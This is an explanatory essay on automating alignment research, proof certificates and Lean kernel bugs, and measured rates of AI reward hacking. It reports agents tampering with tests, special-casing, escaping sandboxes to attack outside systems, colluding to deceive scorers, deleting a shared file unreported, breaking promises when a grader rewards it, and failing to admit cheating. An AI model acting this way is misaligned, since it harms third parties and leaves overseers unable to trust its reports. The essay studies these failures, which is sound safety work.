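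### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. They assume that the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and so have no wish to sabotage the research. Even then, the plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

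At each step, safety research has to produce what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. The estimate should show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the systems given a 1% risk should turn out to be scheming.

Such an estimate depends on fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear criterion for success. People can do some of these tasks reliably. They can easily tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is also systematically flawed, as it is in deciding what a measurement means. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and wait to see what it does, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or signals inside the network, and then judge how far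 the results apply to the real system.

Reviewers will miss some of the errors in these judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues expect them to miss more when AI agents do the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. There will be far more research to review, and some of it may use arguments that no human can follow. These are predictions, as Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, and they grant that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

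Even if every paper is sound, people can make mistakes when combining their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents behave. A made-up example shows how much the shared assumption can matter. Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and a new system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming system had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. Someone who started with even odds should now put the risk of scheming at about 0.1%.

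Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the risk is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. No paper has to contain a mistake for this to happen, since each may state the assumption openly. Ninety more papers of the same kind would leave the risk at about 9%.

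In most sciences, errors like these come out eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, so the agents have to do these tasks well the first time.

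Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for this and find open problems in both. Developers could train an agent on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design good tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may learn the wrong thing. Developers could instead split a hard judgement into easier ones for people to check, but some of the pieces will still be fuzzy, and current schemes have no good way to recombine correlated probabilities.

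### Which alignment research can people judge?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of the field. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- *Number-go-up* research has a quantitative target, such as how rarely a model flatters its users.
- *Normal science* has no single score, but people can run another experiment, test a prediction or check the mathematics.
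- *Conceptual research* offers none of these, so people can only think about it and argue. Philosophy and futurism are typical examples.

The classification does not depend on how much imagination the work takes. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research.

Carlsmith thinks most empirical alignment work is normal science. One of his examples is a 2025 experiment in which language models trained to write insecure code also became misaligned in other ways. Another team can repeat this with different data and test rival explanations. People have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, and Carlsmith believes alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can examine and alter the inside of a neural network far more freely than neuroscientists can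 a brain, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer. Companies also want AI that can do biology and other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problems these fields share with alignment.

Conceptual alignment research includes working out how an AI might become dangerous and planning an overall strategy. It also includes at least part of any safety case, which has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith therefore largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty lies. But Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help, because researchers can run experiments on evaluation itself. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment with a whole collection of papers. These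 experiments would at least measure how many planted errors reviewers miss, though planted errors may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

### Claims that are unsafe to test

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher wrote for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, also objects that the most direct test of a claim is often the most dangerous. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not reveal what it does to people, while a patient's death reveals the harm too late to prevent it.

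Research on making AI more capable can be tested in stages. A company that wants an AI to make money can start it on simulated trades, move on to a small real account, and eventually let it run a business. Each step is more informative and riskier than the last, but the company can survive some losses and learn from them. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned. A safe alternative is to have human reviewers judge the research, but that rewards work for looking good to them. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate than alignment research, in which case the systems that need aligning would arrive before anyone knows how to align them.

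How serious this is depends on whether alignment has useful intermediate tests and on how well lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones. Findings about one model should mostly apply to the next if progress is gradual, but we may learn little from even many safe experiments about a system that differs sharply from its predecessors.

### Ten failures with a score

Measuring known kinds of misbehaviour in small models is clearly safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents mitigate alignment failures when success is measured by benchmarks. The study, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covered ten failures in openly available models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept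 one more hidden from them.

| Failure | What the model does | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in its data | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
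| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets demographics shape what it writes | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Games that pit reward against ethics |
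| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier methods, choose one to try, and write a short paper about it before seeing any results, so it couldn't adjust the explanation to fit them. Other models compared the paper with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Only a separate scoring program had access to the test questions. All five agents could see the scores it returned and build on each other's methods.

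A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half, of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (with three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 33%.

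The researchers had good reason to insist on several benchmarks. When they gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. The winning methods barely changed the average score on the benchmarks that their teams had not seen.

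With the full set of benchmarks, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The selected methods improved on the untrained model in almost every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. In three-turn audits, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

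Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

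The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw how their proposals performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from every score. Reporting the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the best method works. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' advantage may have come mostly from being able to try again. That advantage still matters because an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

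### What a better score means

The hidden benchmarks and the audits make it unlikely that the agents merely learned to pass particular tests. We can reasonably conclude that the trained models show less of ten known bad behaviors, in situations somewhat different from those the agents worked on, though they still show some of them. The best method for reducing sycophancy closed only about a quarter of the gap.

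Instruction-following also got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

The last part of a benchmark gain may also be worth less than the first. The researchers audited four methods each for deception and prompt injection, taken from different places in the ranking. In each case they compared a mid-ranked method with the winner, and it did as well for deception and nearly as well for prompt injection. With so few methods audited, this evidence is only suggestive.

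In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the Opus model's alignment score reached 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples. But the score came from Petri audits, and because the work aimed to improve results on those audits, they were no longer an independent test of it.

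The version of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and describes a setting where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The other version refers to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. This more cautious wording is warranted because people selected the benchmarks and a language model grades the answers on some of them.

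Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they avoid the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so the agents' success doesn't refute that argument. It shows that agents can do alignment research well when the goal is to raise a measured score. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and the study didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Someone would still have to judge what ten better scores imply about a more capable system, and the experiment left out fuzzy tasks of that kind.

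### Proof certificates for AI systems

Like tests of ordinary software, tests of an AI system's behaviour say little about inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to replace them, where possible, with proofs. The document set out a research programme for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system operate only if there was a proof that it would stay within agreed limits. This takes three things:

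1. A mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will act. AI can help to write it, but people have to audit it.
2. A specification of what counts as safe. For example, the probability that the system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. A proof certificate that the system meets the specification in that model, along with a checker that people have formally verified.

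Dalrymple took the idea of a certificate from certifying algorithms, such as the one for greatest common divisors, so an untrusted AI can search for a certificate. The guarantee would cover every starting condition in a stated range, including infinitely many that no one could test.

A heating controller makes a small example. Suppose that every minute it halves the difference between the room's temperature and the target, and that draughts and sunshine then shift the temperature by at most 1 degree. The room starts within 2 degrees of the target. Will it ever be more than 3 degrees off? The certificate is the number 2. If the room is at most 2 degrees off now, then a minute later it is at most

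2/2 + 1 = 2

degrees off, and the same applies to every minute after that. This one line covers all possible weather for all time, which no number of test runs could do. Dalrymple lists *barrier certificates*, which work in roughly this way by marking a boundary that the system cannot cross. For a power grid run by a neural network, finding such a boundary could be extremely hard, while checking it would be much easier.

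Suppose someone opens a window in January and the temperature drops by 4 degrees in a minute. The proof is still valid, but the room is outside its limits because the model of the world wrongly allowed for a drop of only 1 degree.

### One layer of defence

For this reason, some people who work on formal verification describe it as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Attackers can exploit what the specification leaves out, such as how long a computation takes or how a memory chip behaves under unusual use. Many things that people care about also have no adequate specification. Nobody knows how to write down human values as a formula, and a powerful AI that optimised for a flawed formula would probably exploit the flaws.

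These practitioners also doubt that anyone will soon prove much about large neural networks themselves, because methods that have worked on toy versions would take far too many resources on models of realistic size. They would rather verify the ordinary software around the AI. It would be harder for an AI to take over a power grid, for example, if the grid's software had no exploitable bugs.

ARIA's programme has moved in the same direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that training special ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as water systems and air traffic control. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026).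 It concedes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, and focuses first on cybersecurity.

There is some evidence that this can work. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Formal verification used to take too much labour for large systems, but AI may change that. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.

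Ammann points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read carefully. Part of the programme therefore builds tools to help them, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part would monitor a system while it runs and raise an alarm if observations stopped matching the model, for example because someone had opened the window.

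A proof about the software that confines an AI system could also strengthen an overall safety assessment. It doesn't depend on any theory of how AI agents behave, so it would still hold if the assumption shared by the ten papers turned out to be wrong. But it covers only the escape routes in its specification, and deciding whether those are the ones that matter is again a fuzzy task.

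## How do AI systems game the checks?

A check protects the reader only as long as producing a correct result is the easiest way to pass it. Reward hacking doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, including shortcuts. An AI system may exploit a specification that leaves out something people wanted, or get a faulty or unprotected checker to accept a wrong result. It may also attack the files, machines and networks around the check.

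### Specification, checker and environment

A faulty specification can produce results that are just silly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recounts how models at OpenAI learned in training to mention creatures. The company trained new models on their outputs, and several models became fixated on creatures. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a more harmful case from a safety test, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion would have passed a check that measured only free space.

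Misstated theorems and weak tests also let models game the checks, though a model can benefit from them without doing anything odd. In special-casing, which is more blatant, the model writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The program passes every test but is useless for anything else. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also allow less obvious shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored near the task.

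Some of Thaman's tasks let the agent attack the checker by tampering with the functions that evaluate its work. If the agent can edit the tests, a pass is no better evidence than the agent's own claim that the work is correct. People who build benchmarks repeatedly make this sort of mistake. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents, found eight recurring kinds of flaw, and built a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for these flaws. They argue that designers should build benchmarks to withstand attack.

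Attacks on the environment can harm people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

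*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller incident. AISI had accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually used an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

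A sound checker prevents only one of these kinds of gaming, the false proof. Lean would reject a false proof from an agent that had escaped its sandbox, but it would not prevent the escape or detect that the agent had proved the wrong theorem. Its guarantee against false proofs also depends on its kernel, which failed in the summer of 2026.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under a simple procedure. The procedure halves the number if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception to the conjecture despite extensive testing.

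On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement in Lean that can never be true, and reported the bug. De Moura says his team pushed a fix one hour after the report, and a colleague reviewed it before it was merged. New versions of Lean came out the same day.

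A contradiction implies every statement, so the same bug could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as it "disproved" it. The release note credits Kumar with discovering the bug, so the disproof appears to have been a demonstration. That is presumably why Aaronson could still write in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types. The members of an inductive type are built from smaller members, as a tree is built from smaller trees. The type is nested if its definition refers to itself inside another type, for example when each node of a tree holds a *list* of trees. For some nested definitions, the kernel failed to type-check one part. Since Lean checks proofs by checking types, this allowed the kernel to accept a proof of False.

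A mathematician was unlikely to hit this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that people normally write in checks what the bug left unchecked. Only code that bypassed that part could reach the bug. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's logic. But this gives only limited reassurance about unreviewed AI-written proofs, which Lean's developers already assume may contain hostile code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that someone could exploit the bug even when using comparator, the strictest of the four checks that the developers had recommended.

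Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. Someone had reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the Lean report. The disproof put an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted into the part that the kernel skipped. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, offers another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this.

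Bugs in another proof assistant, Rocq, give some support to Breitner's view. In March 2026, people working with Anthropic's Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In August, the software company Red Hat (2026) logged another flaw, which allows Rocq to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Red Hat rated it a medium-severity security vulnerability and entered it in the public catalogue that also lists flaws in browsers and operating systems. Proof assistants have always had bugs, but mostly specialists used to care about them, and few people had a reason to look for them.

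### Does a second checker help?

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. He compared such a checker to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown. In this episode, the independent checker failed along with the kernel.

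Paulson also thinks the extra machinery in Lean's kernel caused the failure. Lean stores each finished proof as an object that another program can check, and systems of this kind tend to have large kernels that include the rules for inductive types. Isabelle and its relatives follow an older design, in which the kernel contains a few basic rules of logic and the programming language prevents any other code from creating a theorem. Developers build inductive types and recursive functions from those rules outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't make a false statement into a theorem. Paulson admits that this is hard work, like "breaking rocks". Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and for readers who care about soundness above all, he recommends two even simpler systems, HOL Light and HOL4.

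Two days later, De Moura concluded instead that both programs should be kept current. He argued that a proof needs two distinct bugs to fool two independent programs, so the second program had made the attack harder and failed only because the copy was out of date.

I find Paulson's case for small kernels stronger than his case against second checkers. The Rocq flaw that Red Hat logged is in the code that handles recursive functions, which is the kind of code he would keep out of the kernel. But his observation that no second checker had ever caught anything is weak evidence, because very few false proofs had got past a kernel. Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. A current version of nanoda would therefore have protected a reader from each of them, though they were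 found by a deliberate search and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them.

How much a second checker adds depends on whether the errors are accidental. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accidental error has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping past each of two unrelated checkers. It will slip past both about once in a million million times. An author who is searching for a way through has much better odds, because it is enough that each checker has a usable bug *somewhere*. If each has a 30% chance of containing one, and the bugs can be combined as they were in July, two checkers fail together with probability

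0.3 × 0.3 = 9%,

and five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

That is an improvement, although much smaller than the million-million figure suggests. It also depends on the checkers having been developed independently. Lean4lean, another alternative kernel, had the same bug as the official one because it reused the official kernel's design for inductive types.

### Verified kernels

Lean's developers responded in October 2026 with the four additional kernels and the command for running them. The command exports a finished project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. Its stricter mode also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning.

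The most interesting of the four is con-leche, the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. De Moura explains that "consistent" here means any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a mathematical world in which all those theorems are true. False isn't true in any such world, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

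This removes programming mistakes in the kernel, such as the July bug. It doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche uses about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds on eight threads.

But the proof is about the program before compilation, and the reader's computer runs the compiled version. So Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug that made con-leche accept a false proof would probably not occur in the Rust compiler too, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

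What does a reader who runs all of this still have to trust?

- The set theory behind the model has to be free of contradictions, because the consistency proof assumes it.
- The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through.
- Something has to translate each program into machine code and run it. Besides the compilers, this includes the code that does arithmetic on very large numbers, and the processor.
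- The export has to contain the theorem that the reader cares about, and the sandbox has to hold.
- The formal statement has to be faithful.

Relying on the official kernel is less circular than it looks, because a bug there would matter only if the consistency proof happened to exploit it, and such bugs have been hard to trigger by accident. But an AI wrote this proof, so Breitner's supervision matters more than it would if a colleague had written it.

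Size is the more immediate problem. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. Unless the tools improve, the AI-written proofs that are hardest for people to read will also be the hardest to recheck with several kernels.

### How often models cheat on tests

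Most AI research relies on tests and scoring scripts rather than a proof kernel. Tests and scripts are far easier to fool, and there are now many measurements of how often models fool them.

MIRI reproduces June 2025 results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions. With the original prompt, the rate was 80%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Asking for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. In that test at least, asking for honest work did not prevent reward hacking.

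*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the test answers in their code or edit the test files. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of this cheating, and adding tests the agents had not seen did little to improve detection. A judge that is too unreliable to supply the reward may therefore still be useful for catching blatant cheating.

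In Thaman's May 2026 benchmark, 13 leading models had exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. A month or two later, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on more than 100 coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's estimate of its "time horizon" unreliable. A model's time horizon is roughly how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model starts to fail too often. The Decoder reports that the estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and far above 16 hours if it counted as success.

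AISI used an automated monitor to check models' attempts at its hacking tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI also checks transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results.

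When asked afterwards, the models often failed to acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and so suggests that the details of training matter a good deal.

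Little is known about how AI systems game checks in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints that users have posted online. A language model labelled 217 of the 3,607 complaints as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. These reports are unverified and come only from people who noticed something and chose to complain, so they show that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory but can't be used to estimate how often.

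An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents using six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy.

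Models that rarely cheat alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On new problems with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

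These experiments were designed to tempt agents to cheat, so the percentages won't carry over directly to a working laboratory. But teams of agents do share their work, and some proposals for checkable research would have them keep a full record of failed attempts. Readers could use that record to see what the agents tried, but other agents could also learn how to cheat from it unless someone hides the cheats from them.

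### What capability training does

A model may be honest because it aims to do the task well or because it expects honesty to be rewarded. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as honesty is rewarded. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic checker in training.

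In one of their examples, the user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data nearby mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

Simply telling a model what its grader likes is a poor test, because a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They wrote made-up papers, news articles and textbooks in which, for instance, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is then

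grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the user wants them).

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 points, one that always follows the user scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, explains that they need both copies because a single copy might write more comprehensions just from having read about them.

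They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

Another experiment tested something more serious than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

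| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed would be rewarded. Its 87% was also close to its figure before it read any of the documents.

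The researchers stress that reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model may do nothing wrong. But the two seem related. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and that version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

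### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, and the news coverage was about how rarely the latest OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat. The primary source, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, defines its figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. (Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, which isn't quite the same.) The scenarios are ordinary tasks in 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

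| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that whole range is well below the 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. New models can still cheat often, as Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out in November, did in nearly a fifth of runs. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

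These results don't contradict the July paper. Højmark and colleagues studied an older model, partway through training and without any safety training, whereas Gray Swan tested finished products. The two also measured different things. The late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time under one belief and 87% under the other. A tester who saw only the first situation would have correctly reported a low rate of dishonesty but learned nothing about the second. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research asks whether the drop in visible misbehaviour means models are becoming aligned, or just better at doing what they think their grader rewards.

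A low cheating rate could have more than one explanation. The simplest is that developers trained their models not to cheat and the training worked, at least in situations like the ones they trained on. That would fit AISI's view that training matters more than raw capability. But a model may instead avoid cheating because it expects to be caught. In that case, the improvement would probably be weaker where the model sees no sign of a grader, or where the grader seems to reward results regardless of how the model gets them.

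The trend did not hold in another AISI test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in hacking tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation and had switched off the filters designed to block such activity. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did well with Gray Swan, came out about two months later. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the model may behave well in everyday tasks and badly in hacking tests. The two sets of results can't show which explanation is right, because they cover different models as well as different tasks.

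## Do incentives push toward checkable results?

The people who benefit from a checkable result are often not the ones who do the work it requires. The author has to build the certificate, which mainly saves work for the reviewer. The reviewer has to run the check, often without pay, and this protects recipients, such as the users of a program, who do none of this work. Companies that develop AI systems have reason to favour checkable work because it gives them good publicity and training rewards that take little effort to produce.

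Bug bounties show these incentives more clearly than most research does, because the rewards have explicit prices. A company or project pays outsiders who report security flaws, and a small team has to work out which reports describe real flaws. A convincing report used to take hours to write, which kept the number of bad ones manageable until language models made them quick to produce.

### curl and the end of its bounty

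curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project opened its bounty in 2019, and researchers earned more than $100,000 from it for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

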